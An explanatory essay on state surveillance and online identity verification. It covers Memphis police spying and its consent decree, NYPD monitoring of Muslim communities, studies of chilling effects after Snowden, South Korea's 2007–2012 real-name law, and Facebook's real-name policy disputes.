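Memphis police set up a Domestic Intelligence Unit around 1965. In 1968 two undercover officers infiltrated the sanitation workers' effort to form a union, the dispute that brought Martin Luther King Jr. to Memphis, where he was killed. According to the ACLU of Tennessee, the unit later monitored the NAACP, the SCLC, Black students and schoolteachers. By 1976 its budget was almost $1 million.

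That August, Eric Carter, a former student who belonged to an anti-war veterans' group, discovered that his old roommate had been an undercover officer. He asked to see his file, and the police burned it. On 10 September the ACLU obtained a court order protecting the remaining files, but before anyone could deliver it, the mayor had the police burn ten filing cabinets' worth.

The ACLU and two residents sued, and in 1978 the city accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kendrick v. Chandler* explains that the decree banned "political intelligence", meaning gathering information about anyone's beliefs, opinions or associations. For example, the police could not pose as members of a group for that purpose, or note names and licence plates at lawful meetings to keep a record of who came. They could still investigate crimes,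 but the police director had to approve any investigation that might collect information about protected speech. The city denied breaking the law.

In 2017 four activists sued after finding their names on a list of 81 people who police apparently thought needed an escort at City Hall. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Blanchard v. City of Memphis*, Judge Jon McCalla dismissed their claims because they had not been parties to the 1978 decree. The ACLU of Tennessee continued the case, although the city argued that a different ACLU body had signed the decree. The decree protected every Memphis resident, but it was enforceable only because one organisation still existed 40 years later and could prove its identity.

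The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Opinion and Order* (2018) describes how Sergeant Timothy Reynolds used a fake Facebook account to monitor protests. He created the account in 2009, under the name "Bob Smith", to investigate gangs, and began using it to follow protests in 2016. He became Facebook friends with hundreds of people, including activists, and asked about plans for future demonstrations. On a superior's orders, he also persuaded an activist to admit "Bob Smith" to a private group, to test whether the account could help the police anticipate protests. He learned that members planned to disrupt the city's zoo. The police later discovered an attempt to hack the zoo's computers. They could lawfully have investigated that attempt with the director's approval.

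The account was part of a larger effort. Officers searched social media for "Black Lives Matter", identified protesters from a live camera feed and a Facebook post, and put them on a map of who knew whom. They also shared personal information with outsiders, including the head of security at AutoZone, a car-parts company. Most of this work involved the police's Office of Homeland Security, originally set up for counterterrorism. By 2016 and 2017 terrorism threats took up only about 35% of its time, according to its commander, and protests took up much of the rest. The Church Committee had described the same kind of shift away from an original purpose 40 years earlier.

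The city said it had acted to protect public safety. In July 2016 a protest had blocked an interstate highway bridge over the Mississippi, and the police wanted to prevent a repeat. McCalla praised their handling of that protest and found no evidence that they had any overall objective other than public safety. But the decree banned political intelligence whatever the motive, so he held the city in contempt. He blamed poor training more than malice, because officers had thought the ban covered only partisan spying.

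The ACLU won on some points but did not prove that the police had harassed anyone or interfered with their speech. One activist testified that he had avoided visiting relatives for fear of surveillance, and a minister said that she felt targeted, but McCalla found this insufficient. The ruling includes no estimate of how much safer the monitoring made Memphis.

McCalla ordered better training, appointed an independent monitor and required the police to file their social media search terms with the court every three months. In 2020 he found that the police had left out searches made from officers' personal Facebook accounts. The *Amended Judgment and Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, 2020) now allows undercover accounts for criminal investigations, but prohibits the police from creating them to gather intelligence on people because of their beliefs or associations.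 In June 2026 the ACLU asked the court to find the city in contempt again, this time over the use of pepper spray and other force at a political march. The monitor, who should have finished in 2025, was still in place, according to *ACLU-TN's Motion for an Order to Show Cause* (ACLU of Tennessee, 2026).

### Could identity checks have exposed the police?

"Bob Smith" was a sockpuppet run by the state. FBI agents had used similar deception on paper. They wrote the letter to King and were instructed to send student protesters false notices that events had been cancelled. An effective check on false accounts could therefore protect these groups from the state as well as from private impostors.

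How well verification guards against undercover accounts depends on the kind of check. Proof of humanity would not have stopped Reynolds, because he was a real person who needed only one account, though it might stop an officer who wanted 50. If Facebook had kept his legal name on file, it could have discovered that "Bob Smith" was a police sergeant, but the activists would have learned this only if Facebook had told them. Facebook already required people to use their real names, yet the account had been running for about seven years when Reynolds began using it against protesters.

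Showing verified names to everyone in the group would have given the activists a better chance of spotting him, but it would also have given any informant a verified list of members. Many of the people who reported on these groups used their real names. The Sovereignty Commission paid Black Mississippians for information about their own communities, and these informants could have passed an identity check.

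## Police surveillance of mosques in New York and the measurement of self-censorship

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York Police Department (NYPD) secretly set out to learn where the region's Muslims lived, ate, prayed and talked. Most of what the public knows about this surveillance comes from internal documents that the Associated Press began publishing in August 2011, and from the lawsuits that followed.

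A police team called the Demographics Unit, later renamed the Zone Assessment Unit, mapped Muslim communities using a list of "ancestries of interest" that covered 28 countries and "American Black Muslim". *Mapping Muslims* (2013), a report by the Muslim civil liberties coalition MACLC and the legal organisations CLEAR and AALDEF, describes how plainclothes officers known as "rakers" sat in cafés and halal butchers' shops and wrote daily reports of what they heard. Informants known as "crawlers" recorded what imams and worshippers said in mosques. Some informants brought up terrorism or another sensitive subject and reported the reply, a tactic the police called "create and capture". In Syrian and Egyptian neighbourhoods, the unit concentrated on Muslims and passed over Jews and Christians from the same countries.

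The NYPD paid particular attention to students. Its Intelligence Division identified 31 Muslim student associations in New York and listed at least seven as "of concern", in some cases because members were politically active. Officers read the students' email lists, Yahoo groups and blogs every day and noted who posted events. One undercover officer went on a student rafting trip and recorded how often the group prayed.

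In *Hassan v. City of New York*, decided by the federal Third Circuit appeals court in 2015, Muslims in New Jersey alleged that the New York police kept photographs and licence plate numbers of worshippers, the names of professors and students, and reports on every mosque within 100 miles of the city. They also alleged that the police kept databases of converts who took Arabic names and of Muslims who took names that sounded Western.

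In June 2012 Assistant Chief Thomas Galati, who had commanded the Intelligence Division since 2006, testified about what the Demographics Unit had produced. "I never made a lead from rhetoric that came from a Demographics report," he said, according to Newsday. He did not recall any leads from before 2006 either, though he said there might have been some. He still considered the unit an important tool.

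Galati's testimony was about one unit, and the NYPD also ran informants in separate investigations of particular people. Critics have overstated what he said. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Settlement Reached in NYPD Muslim Surveillance Lawsuit* states that, by the department's own admission, its surveillance of Muslims failed to produce a single lead.

### The department's defence

The City of New York gave the fullest defence of the surveillance in a 2013 court filing, *Defendants' Brief in Opposition to Class Counsel's Motion for Injunctive Relief*. The brief was part of *Handschu v. Special Services Division*, a lawsuit begun in 1971 over police spying on political groups. That lawsuit produced the Handschu guidelines, which still govern such investigations in New York.

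The city argued that the Demographics Unit was never meant to generate leads, only to tell detectives where to look in an emergency. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, the unit sent officers to neighbourhoods where people from the Caucasus lived, in case the bombers tried to hide there or anyone attacked the residents in revenge. But CBS News' *NYPD*, a 2012 Associated Press story, reported that police had hoped the unit would give early warning of terrorism, which is hard to reconcile with the city's argument.

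The brief also maintained that officers rarely wrote down what people said. Of 4,247 field reports over three years, 207 contained conversations, and only six of those mentioned a name. These figures are useful, but they don't cover informants in mosques, and part of the period fell after the Associated Press had exposed the unit. In 161 of the 207 reports, the conversations were reactions to events such as the death of Osama bin Laden or the Arab Spring. The city said these helped it to anticipate violence by or against the communities concerned. But they were also a record of political opinions, which the police didn't need in order to map where people live.

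The city said it investigated mosques and student groups only where there was a "possibility of unlawful activity", the lowest threshold in the guidelines, and that lawyers reviewed each case. It pointed out that a 2006 report had listed only 53 of the city's 250 or more mosques as "of concern", and that nine members of local Muslim student associations had been arrested since 2001 for plotting attacks. It also said the informant whose account the plaintiffs relied on had been part of an inquiry into specific people, one of whom later pleaded guilty to federal terrorism-related crimes.

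The threat was real, but the surveillance's effect on it is disputed. The city counted 25 plots linked to New York since 2001 and credited the Intelligence Division with at least a significant role in foiling ten of them. *Mapping Muslims* cites a ProPublica investigation of an earlier official list of 14 plots. The investigation found that only three were serious potential attacks and that the NYPD had prevented none of them.

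A later inspection partly supported each side. In 2016 the NYPD's inspector general, an independent city watchdog, examined a sample of political investigations that had closed between 2010 and 2015. According to the City of New York's summary, the department had met the threshold for opening an investigation in every case, but in more than half it had let its authorisation lapse before renewing it. Meeting the threshold every time may reflect careful police work or a very low threshold. More than 95% of the investigations concerned Muslims or people associated with Islam, according to a footnote cited by Just Security.

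### *Hassan* and the settlements

The New Jersey plaintiffs sued in 2012. Syed Farhaj Hassan, a soldier who had worked in military intelligence, said he went to mosque much less often because he feared for his security clearance. Two mosques named in a police report said they had lost worshippers and donations, and a religious foundation said it had dropped controversial topics from its programmes. Students said they avoided discussing their faith.

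A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, reasoning in part that the police had more likely been looking for terrorists than trying to discriminate. The Third Circuit reversed in October 2015. It held that *Laird v. Tatum*, the 1972 ruling against people who claimed only a "subjective" chill, did not bar the suit, because the plaintiffs alleged that the police had singled them out by religion, and unequal treatment is itself an injury. The treatment could be unconstitutional even if the police were not hostile to Islam. The city would have to justify it with evidence, not just an appeal to national security.

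This ruling made it easier for a religious minority to get into court, but the judges reached it without relying on the chilling effect. The case never went to trial, so nobody tested the claims about falling attendance against the mosques' own figures.

The city had also argued that the Associated Press, not the police, caused any harm by revealing the programme. The court rejected this defence, but the argument still matters for measurement because people can change their behaviour only in response to surveillance they know about or suspect. Comparing attendance before and after August 2011 would show the effect of the news, but many New York Muslims had already suspected the surveillance for years.

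The NYPD closed the mapping unit in 2014 under a new commissioner, William Bratton. The ACLU welcomed the closure in *NYPD Shuts Unit That Mapped Muslim Communities* but warned that other units might continue its work. Two New York cases, *Handschu* and *Raza v. City of New York*, ended in a joint settlement. The ACLU's *Second and Final Judge Approves Settlement on NYPD Muslim Surveillance* (2017) describes new rules on investigations and an independent civilian representative inside the department to check for abuses. The city also agreed not to rely on a 2007 police report on radicalisation, according to the ACLU's *Raza v. City of New York*. That report had treated growing a beard, giving up alcohol and taking part in community activism as possible warning signs.

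The *Hassan* plaintiffs settled in April 2018. The NYPD agreed not to conduct suspicionless surveillance on the basis of religion or ethnicity, and to publish a policy guide that the plaintiffs could comment on. WNYC's *NYPD Pays $1 Million, Vows Surveillance Reforms After Settling with Muslims* put the damages at $72,500, of which Hassan received $5,000. The plaintiffs had also asked the court to order the erasure of unlawfully obtained records about them, but the Center for Constitutional Rights does not list erasure among the settlement's terms.

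### What 57 people said they had stopped doing

*Mapping Muslims* draws on interviews with 57 American Muslims, all but two from New York City. They included imams, students, business owners and former employees of the Intelligence Division. Most spoke only on condition of anonymity, and some would not let the researchers mention even their college or country of origin. Civil rights lawyers were among those who asked for this.

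Some people had given up religious activities. Ahsan Samad, a 26-year-old from Brooklyn, stopped going to his mosque regularly after two detectives came to his home and questioned him about what he did online. A man who learned that a friend from his mosque was an undercover officer stayed away for a year, and now prays and leaves without talking to anyone. Imams avoided private counselling because they could not tell whether a question was sincere or came from an informant.

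More often, people continued an activity but changed how they did it. A Sunday school teacher shared news articles about the NYPD on Facebook but never added a comment. The owner of a hookah bar kept Al Jazeera off the television. Students avoided the word "jihad", which in everyday religious use can mean a struggle to improve oneself. One student had become wary of an Arabic slang word for a good-looking person because it literally means "missile".

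Two of the stories involve identity checks. A man who had reported a phone theft refused to give his name when police called back, because it was obviously Arabic and Muslim. A student leader declined an officer's offer to register his phone in case he lost it. Both services were probably harmless and might have helped. The surveillance had made it hard to believe that a name given to one part of the police would stay there. *Mapping Muslims* cites NYPD documents that instruct intelligence officers to draw on local precincts' knowledge.

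Mosques had also begun checking identities. One administrator asked newcomers where they came from and which mosque they had attended before. An activist said he wanted no new friends unless he knew their families. Converts and former prisoners, who often had nobody to vouch for them, came under the most suspicion. These checks may not have kept out many informants. Shamiur Rahman, whom police recruited at 19 after a marijuana arrest, met students through Facebook, told them he wanted to strengthen his faith, and slept at the home of one of them, Asad Dandia. *When Counterterrorism Comes for You* (Dandia and Ahmed, 2026) recounts that Dandia later joined a lawsuit against the NYPD.

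The interviews are good evidence of how surveillance can change behaviour, but not of how often it does. The researchers found people through organisations that opposed the programme, sought out many whose mosques or businesses appeared in police files, and told them that the study was about the programme's effects. Every interviewee reported some harm, which is unsurprising in a group chosen this way. The sample could also understate the harm, because many of the business owners named in the files refused to talk.

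The study also lacked a comparison group and any records from before the surveillance. Besides the police, its subjects were dealing with the FBI, which had its own informants, and with hostility from strangers and employers. Some effects may have been brief. A college chaplain said that students avoided the prayer room in the week the news broke, but did not say how long this lasted.

### Counting the searches people did not make

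The best opportunity to measure a chilling effect on a large scale came in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). Internet users around the world learned at about the same time that the NSA might be collecting their data, so researchers could compare users' behaviour before and after the news.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by nearly 30% immediately after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, and the trend changed from rising to falling. The less sensitive articles Penney used for comparison did not show the same pattern.

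The main difficulty is that news strongly affects what people look up. Penney set aside the article on Hamas because its traffic was unusual. The Boston bombing was less than two months before the disclosures, and a surge of interest in terrorism that spring could make the drop in June look larger than it was. The study also has only 32 monthly observations, and page counts don't show who stopped reading or why.

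In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government or embarrass them in front of friends and family. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell relative to the others, by about two percentage points in an early version of the paper.

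This study covers hundreds of search terms, so a single news story would distort its results less than Penney's, and its smaller estimate is probably more reliable. But Google publishes only a relative index of search volume, not the number of searches, and the people who rated how risky each term was may have judged differently from the people searching. People could also have made the same searches on a more private search engine.

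Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) reported an experiment with 255 participants. Some saw a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. All then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against Islamic State, and said whether they would comment on it, share it or like it. The reminder made participants less willing to speak out if they thought most others disagreed with them, mainly when they also thought surveillance was justified.

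The "minority opinions" that news coverage described surveillance as silencing were those of anyone who felt outnumbered in their views on air strikes, not those of an ethnic or religious group. Random assignment makes it much more likely that the reminder of surveillance caused the difference. But participants only said what they would do, about one post, and the effect depends on splitting a small sample several ways.

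Studies of watched minorities are scarcer and weaker. Dawinder Sidhu surveyed about 300 Muslim Americans for a 2007 article and found that roughly 8% had changed how they used the internet because they thought the government was monitoring it. Sidhu did not survey non-Muslims, and the survey predates the Associated Press stories and Snowden's disclosures. The large studies rely on Wikipedia and Google totals, which can't distinguish Muslim New Yorkers from other users.

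### Are the effects small, brief or imagined?

Sceptics have a reasonable case. In *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013), the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick argued that courts had based doctrine on guesses about how people respond to legal risk, with little evidence. Surveys have not entirely filled the gap. In a 2017 survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, also by Penney, 62% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online if they knew the government was monitoring them. In Sidhu's survey, only 8% said they had actually changed their internet use. The groups and questions differ, but people may well overestimate how much they would change.

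Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) used browsing and search data and found that the disclosures produced only a brief rise in interest in privacy, with little lasting change in behaviour. This makes it less likely that ordinary users changed their behaviour greatly and permanently, but it does not directly contradict Penney's Wikipedia study, since someone can avoid an article on al-Qaeda without installing privacy software.

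The strongest reply is that an average over all users is the wrong measure. Most people who read about the NSA had little reason to think the agency was interested in them, but a student whose association appeared in an NYPD file had very good reason to think the police were. A two-point fall across a whole country could be two points for everyone or a much larger fall in a few communities, and the published data can't show which. The reply is plausible and supports collecting better data, but it isn't evidence that the larger effect exists.

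Penney's book *Chilling Effects* (2025) argues that surveillance not only frightens people into silence but also pushes them to conform, so they keep speaking but say what seems safe. A count of posts or page views would miss most of this. The interviews in *Mapping Muslims*, which describe careful jokes and news links posted without comment, fit the theory well. But the theory is harder to disprove than one that predicts only silence, because both silence and continued speech can count in its favour. A good test would have to examine what people wrote before and after surveillance.

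Surveillance can also prompt people to enter politics. *Mapping Muslims* warned that surveillance was deterring a generation of Muslim students from becoming leaders. But Sundaram (2026), in *How post-9/11 Islamophobia sparked a Muslim political awakening in NYC*, profiles three senior officials under Zohran Mamdani, New York's first Muslim mayor, whose experiences after 2001 helped draw them into public life. One is Ramzi Kassem, who helped edit *Mapping Muslims*. Their careers count against the bleakest predictions, but a profile of people who succeeded can't show how many others kept quiet.

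None of the quantitative studies measures the effect of identity verification. Wikipedia readers did not have to give a name before or after June 2013, and Stoycheff's participants learned that someone might be watching but did not have to upload a passport before commenting. Verification might deter people more because it removes any doubt about whether an official could identify them, or less if they trust the company that runs the check or forget about it after signing up. A direct test would compare counts of what people posted before and after a verification rule took effect on a known date. South Korea's real-name law made such a comparison possible.

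## South Korea's real-name law, 2007 to 2012

From July 2007, South Koreans had to prove who they were before they could comment on the country's largest websites. Legislators had introduced a narrower rule in 2004, requiring people to enter their resident registration number, which the state gives every citizen, before posting on election-related sites. Incumbent politicians were worried about how online speech might affect results, according to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. Cases of online shaming around 2005 then built support for a wider rule. In one, which Cho and Kim recount in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. A witness posted photographs of her, and strangers identified her within days.

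The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012), the ruling that ended the law, describes which sites it covered. The law first applied to portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and to news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for all sites, and the number of covered sites rose from 37 to 153. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), exempted blogs, social networks and members-only sites because it considered them private. The law would therefore have covered a church member's comment on a news story about the church, but not a post in the church's closed forum.

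Most sites paid a credit-rating agency to check the user's name against a resident registration number, mobile phone number or credit card. The site had to keep the identity record for as long as the post stayed up and for six months afterwards. Users could still post under a nickname, so the check did not reveal their identity to other readers.

### Did abuse fall?

According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), the KCC classed 13.9% of forum messages as malicious in 2007, and the share fell by 0.9 percentage points in 2008. Poynter (2012) reported this as a 0.9% decrease, but a drop from 13.9% to 13.0% is a decrease of about 6%. Such a small drop makes a dramatic improvement unlikely, but there was no control group, so the figures can't show whether abuse would have risen without the law.

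Cho and Kim used a better design. (Some catalogues list Alessandro Acquisti as a third author.) They collected more than two million posts from a portal's political forum, where people used nicknames, and a smaller set from a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and compared the change with that over the same weeks of 2006. The results for the nickname forum were as follows.

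| Share of posts with a swear word | 2007, before the law | 2007, after the law | 2006, earlier period | 2006, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Users with one post a month | 19.0% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Users with 16 or more posts a month | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Swearing fell by more than a quarter in 2007, but had risen in the same weeks of 2006. The heaviest users swore in few of their posts, but wrote so many that they accounted for more than half of the fall. On the newspaper forum the share stayed at about 4.7%. Cho and Kim also report that slanderous posts on the nickname forum fell from 31% to 23%, but their own counts of posts imply a much smaller drop, to between 28% and 30%.

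The law's effect on individual users is less clear. Of 199 users who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after it, compared with 30% of a similar group in 2006. Cho and Kim divided these users by how often they posted and found that light users had improved and heavy users had got worse, the reverse of the pattern in the totals. This result is probably misleading, because they compared each 2007 group with the average for everyone in 2006. People who post every day have more chances to swear two months running than people who post once a month, whatever the law.

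The study has another difficulty, which Cho and Kim mention only in a footnote. Most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up before 2007, and existing users did not have to do anything when the law took effect. If that was true of the nickname forum, its users were no easier to identify in August than in June. They may have sworn less because publicity about the law reminded them that the site knew who they were, in which case the study measured the effect of a warning more than the effect of verification.

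The evidence on participation is mixed too. Posts on the nickname forum fell by about 10% in the first 60 days, though the number of people posting fell by only 4%. Over six months, posts more than doubled, and Cho and Kim concluded that the law had no lasting effect on participation. But those months included the campaign for the December 2007 presidential election, which could easily have hidden such an effect. There is also slight evidence that people left the nickname forum. Only 31% of its users posted again in the month after the law, compared with 37% in the same month of 2006, while the equivalent figure for the newspaper forum rose. Neither Cho and Kim nor the KCC looked separately at users who had particular reason to fear the state.

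### The 2011 breach and the move to foreign sites

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Korea Times reported that the two sites had a combined 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people, but that the company did not yet know how many were affected. The hackers stole names, email addresses, phone numbers, and encrypted passwords and resident registration numbers. The KCC called the breach the country's biggest. The next month the government was planning to scrap the real-name system, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011), but the law remained in force for another year.

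Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argued that the law had made the breach worse. This is plausible, but the law was not the only cause. Large sites had collected registration numbers before the law required it, and the KCC's exemption for social networks probably covered much of Cyworld. The law contributed mainly by making this common business practice mandatory, so a covered site could no longer protect its commenters by choosing not to identify them.

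Some sites could avoid that duty because they were based abroad. In 2009 Google refused to verify YouTube's users and turned off uploads and comments for people in South Korea. Global Voices noted that users could restore both just by changing their country setting. This made the law easy to avoid on YouTube, but Google's refusal didn't protect anyone who stayed on a Korean portal.

Korean companies blamed the law for driving users to foreign competitors. An unnamed portal official quoted in Asia Economy's *Political Circles Snapping at Every Opportunity* said domestic platforms had declined because of it while YouTube benefited. The official had an interest in blaming the law, and YouTube was also growing quickly in countries without one like it. Some users surely left to avoid the check, but nobody seems to have counted them.

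### The arrest of "Minerva"

In January 2009 prosecutors arrested Park Dae-sung, who had criticised the government's economic policy under the name "Minerva" on a forum run by the portal Daum. He had become famous for predicting the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. The prosecutors charged him under an older telecommunications law with spreading false information. A court acquitted him that April, and in December 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the offence.

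The real-name law did not create the offence for which Park was arrested, and investigators can often trace a writer from an internet address without it, though critics of the law often cite his case. The law is relevant because it required large portals to hold a verified identity for each new critic who posted, while another law let investigators request users' details without a warrant. The arrest also makes the law's chilling effect harder to measure. Someone who stopped writing about the economy in 2009 may have feared the identity check, being arrested like Park, or both.

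### Why the Constitutional Court struck the law down

Media Today, an online newspaper, and three people who had been unable to post anonymously challenged the law in 2010. The KCC replied that the law did not restrict anonymous speech because it did not require sites to publish anyone's name. On 23 August 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously ruled against the KCC.

The judges held that the constitution protects speaking without revealing one's identity to anyone, including the site. They did not accept that the law was censorship, because it applied to every post regardless of content. They agreed that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that an identity check was a suitable means, since people who know they can be traced may take more care.

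But the judges thought the state could achieve that aim with less intrusive methods. Victims could already ask a site to remove or block a post, sue its author or go to the police, who could trace many authors by their internet addresses. An author might avoid being traced by using someone else's computer, but might also pass the identity check with someone else's name and registration number. The judges also objected that a site might have to keep an identity record indefinitely if nobody deleted the post. They thought the law put investigators' convenience first and treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers.

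The Court then weighed the law's benefits against its harms. The KCC's own research had found no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts, and users could switch to foreign sites. As for the harms, people who were unsure what was illegal would probably keep quiet. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without registration numbers often could not post at all. Stored identities might leak, or investigators might use them for other purposes.

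The judges predicted that the law would make people keep quiet, but cited no count of users who had stopped posting. They did not need one, because they expected the state to show a clear benefit before it restricted speech in advance. The ruling gives anonymity only limited protection, since the judges objected to registering everyone beforehand but accepted that police could trace an author after an illegal post. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in its 2021 ruling on California's charity donors.

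The separate election rule, which required news sites to verify the name of anyone who posted support for or opposition to a party or candidate during a campaign, lasted longer. The Court struck it down too in January 2021, ruling that it violated the right to speak anonymously, users' control of their personal data and the freedom of the press, according to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). But in December 2022 it upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, by five votes to four, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. People may therefore have to identify themselves to a public body before they can criticise it on its own website.

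### New proposals in 2026

AI-written comments have since appeared on Korean news sites, though probably not in overwhelming numbers. *XDAC* (2025) describes a detector that flagged 27,029 of 5.24 million comments on Naver, the leading news portal, or about 0.5%. *A Case Study on AI Comment Detection Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that another detector classed between 1.5% and 3.8% of comments from the 2025 presidential election as AI-written, and treats this as a minimum. Both figures could be too high, because a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of human comments would, from those errors alone, flag about twice as many comments as XDAC's did.

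The proposals closest to restoring verification target foreigners more than AI. In February 2026 the legislator Lee Jun-seok and colleagues introduced a bill that would make platforms check users' nationality and block most foreigners from commenting on political news during election periods. Another bill that month would require large platforms to act against manipulation from overseas, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026).

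Supporters of such measures gained new evidence in August. Researchers at the university KAIST analysed about 110 million Naver comments written between 2006 and 2025, starting from 70 accounts that a national security institute had linked to foreign countries. They identified 23,998 suspicious accounts among some four million users, Kim (2026) reported in the *Electronic Times*. The accounts mostly inflamed existing disputes and attacked politicians on both sides. The next day the opposition leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, promised to push for labels showing commenters' nationality, according to Song (2026) in Newspim. But the researchers had inferred the foreign links from the accounts' comments and behaviour, which does not prove who ran them.

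Another, older argument for real names does not depend on foreign interference. In Son and Jeong's *Internet Real-Name System*, a published debate, the law professor Jeong Wan argues that asking for a name is not a punishment, and that protecting what people would not write under their own names may encourage crime. Son Ji-won, a lawyer at the digital rights group Open Net, replies that the real-name system sacrifices the freedom of the well-behaved majority.

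In *Legislation Driven by Anti-Foreigner Sentiment in the Name of Elections* (2026), Open Net called Lee's bill a de facto revival of the old system. To exclude foreigners, a platform would have to check Koreans too, and Open Net expects this to deter government critics, minorities and whistleblowers in particular. It also argues that manipulators could get around the check with proxy accounts, and that regulating automated accounts would be more effective. The bill's purpose is to silence foreigners, which the Court counted as a harm of the old system in 2012.

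Verification would somewhat hinder an operator who wanted thousands of Korean accounts, because each account would need a different person's identity. But leaks like the one in 2011 can supply those identities.

The measures that have taken effect so far punish or remove harmful content without requiring commenters' names. Naver said that from April 2026 it would close comments on any article where its AI filter found too much abuse (Asia Economy, *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments*, 2026). Since July, courts have been able to order news organisations and influencers who spread falsehoods for profit or to cause harm to pay up to five times the proven loss (JURIST, *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information*, 2026). The parliament's research service has warned that the combination of penalties could increase self-censorship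 (Seo, iNews24, 2026).

The July law may also encourage real-name rules without requiring them. In August Samsung Electronics began showing authors' names on a staff forum that had been anonymous. Kwon (2026) reported in iNews24 that the new law influenced the decision, along with defamatory posts and a labour ministry warning about workplace bullying. Employees who criticise company policy there must now do so under names their employer can see.

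## Real-name rules on Facebook and in news comments

South Korea's law required websites to verify their users' identities but let users post under nicknames. Facebook has done nearly the reverse since it began in 2004 as an online directory of Harvard students. It has expected people to show the name they use in everyday life but has not usually asked new users to prove that the name is theirs. Facebook also chose this rule itself rather than being required to by law, so American users could not invoke the First Amendment against it.

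### How Facebook enforced the rule

Facebook usually checked a name after someone complained about it. The Nameless Coalition (2015), an alliance that included the ACLU, Human Rights Watch and the Black civil rights organisation Color of Change, described the process in an open letter to the company. Any user could report a name as fake, without evidence and as often as they liked. The person reported then had ten days to send identification. Anyone who missed the deadline lost access to their account and had no right of appeal.

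Enforcing a real-name rule through user reports took little effort, but it let anyone with a grudge target other people's accounts. In September 2014 Facebook began locking out hundreds of people who used stage names or nicknames, many of them drag performers. One was Sister Roma, a San Francisco activist, who had to switch to a legal name, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook apologizes to LGBT community over real-name policy*. Facebook's chief product officer, Chris Cox, apologised on 1 October. Metro Weekly's *Facebook offers apology to drag community for “real name” and identification policy* (2014) reproduces his statement, which said that one individual had reported several hundred of these accounts. Staff missed the pattern because they handled several hundred thousand reports a week, 99% of which, Cox said, concerned "bad actors doing bad things". Even if that figure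 is right, the other 1% would be several thousand reports a week against people who had done nothing wrong.

Cox said a library card or piece of mail would do as proof. The Nameless Coalition objected that such documents usually carry a legal name too, which doesn't help transgender people who have not changed theirs. Facebook also rejected some Native Americans' legal names because they did not look like names. In early 2015, for example, it suspended the account of Lakota writer Dana Lone Hill. Facebook's rules at the time also prohibited religious titles, and the coalition listed clergy among the people affected.

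Complying was more dangerous for some users than losing the account. The coalition said Facebook had restored accounts under the legal names on users' documents, which exposed the users to abusive former partners and political enemies. An Indian user called Preetha left out her surname in daily life because it revealed her caste. When Facebook restored her account, it displayed the surname, according to The Open University.

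The rule had caused problems for dissidents for years. In November 2010 Facebook took down "We Are All Khaled Said", an Egyptian page against police brutality, because Wael Ghonim ran it from an account with a false name. Facebook restored the page after an Egyptian activist in the United States agreed to be its administrator under her own name, as Ghonim recounts in his memoir *Revolution 2.0* (2012). Few Egyptians who needed to hide from the police would have had a friend abroad who could do the same. Activists later used the page to help organise the protests of January 2011.

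Google made a similar rule for its social network, Google+, in 2011, two years after refusing to verify YouTube's users in South Korea. It suspended accounts whose names looked invented, and the dispute became known as the "nymwars". In January 2012 Google began to accept established pseudonyms from people who could show they were already known by them. This helped well-known bloggers more than people who had just started to write under a false name for safety. Google dropped the restrictions in July 2014 and apologised. Google+ was never nearly as popular as Facebook, so it had more to gain from dropping them.

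### What Facebook changed

Facebook kept its rule but softened the enforcement. In December 2015, *Community Support FYI* (Osofsky and Gage, 2015) announced that people who reported a name would have to explain why. Users asked to verify a name could describe special circumstances and would keep access to their accounts for seven days during the process. Schultz (2015), replying to the coalition on Facebook's behalf, said the company would delete identity documents shortly after 30 days. That is a much smaller record than South Korean sites had to keep, though the verified name stays on the account.

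Facebook did not agree to the coalition's first request, to allow pseudonyms for users whose everyday names would put them in danger. EFF, a digital rights group that had signed the letter, called the reply a step in the right direction but said it left some users out. In July 2016, Facebook still had a rule that a profile name should appear on a document from its list.

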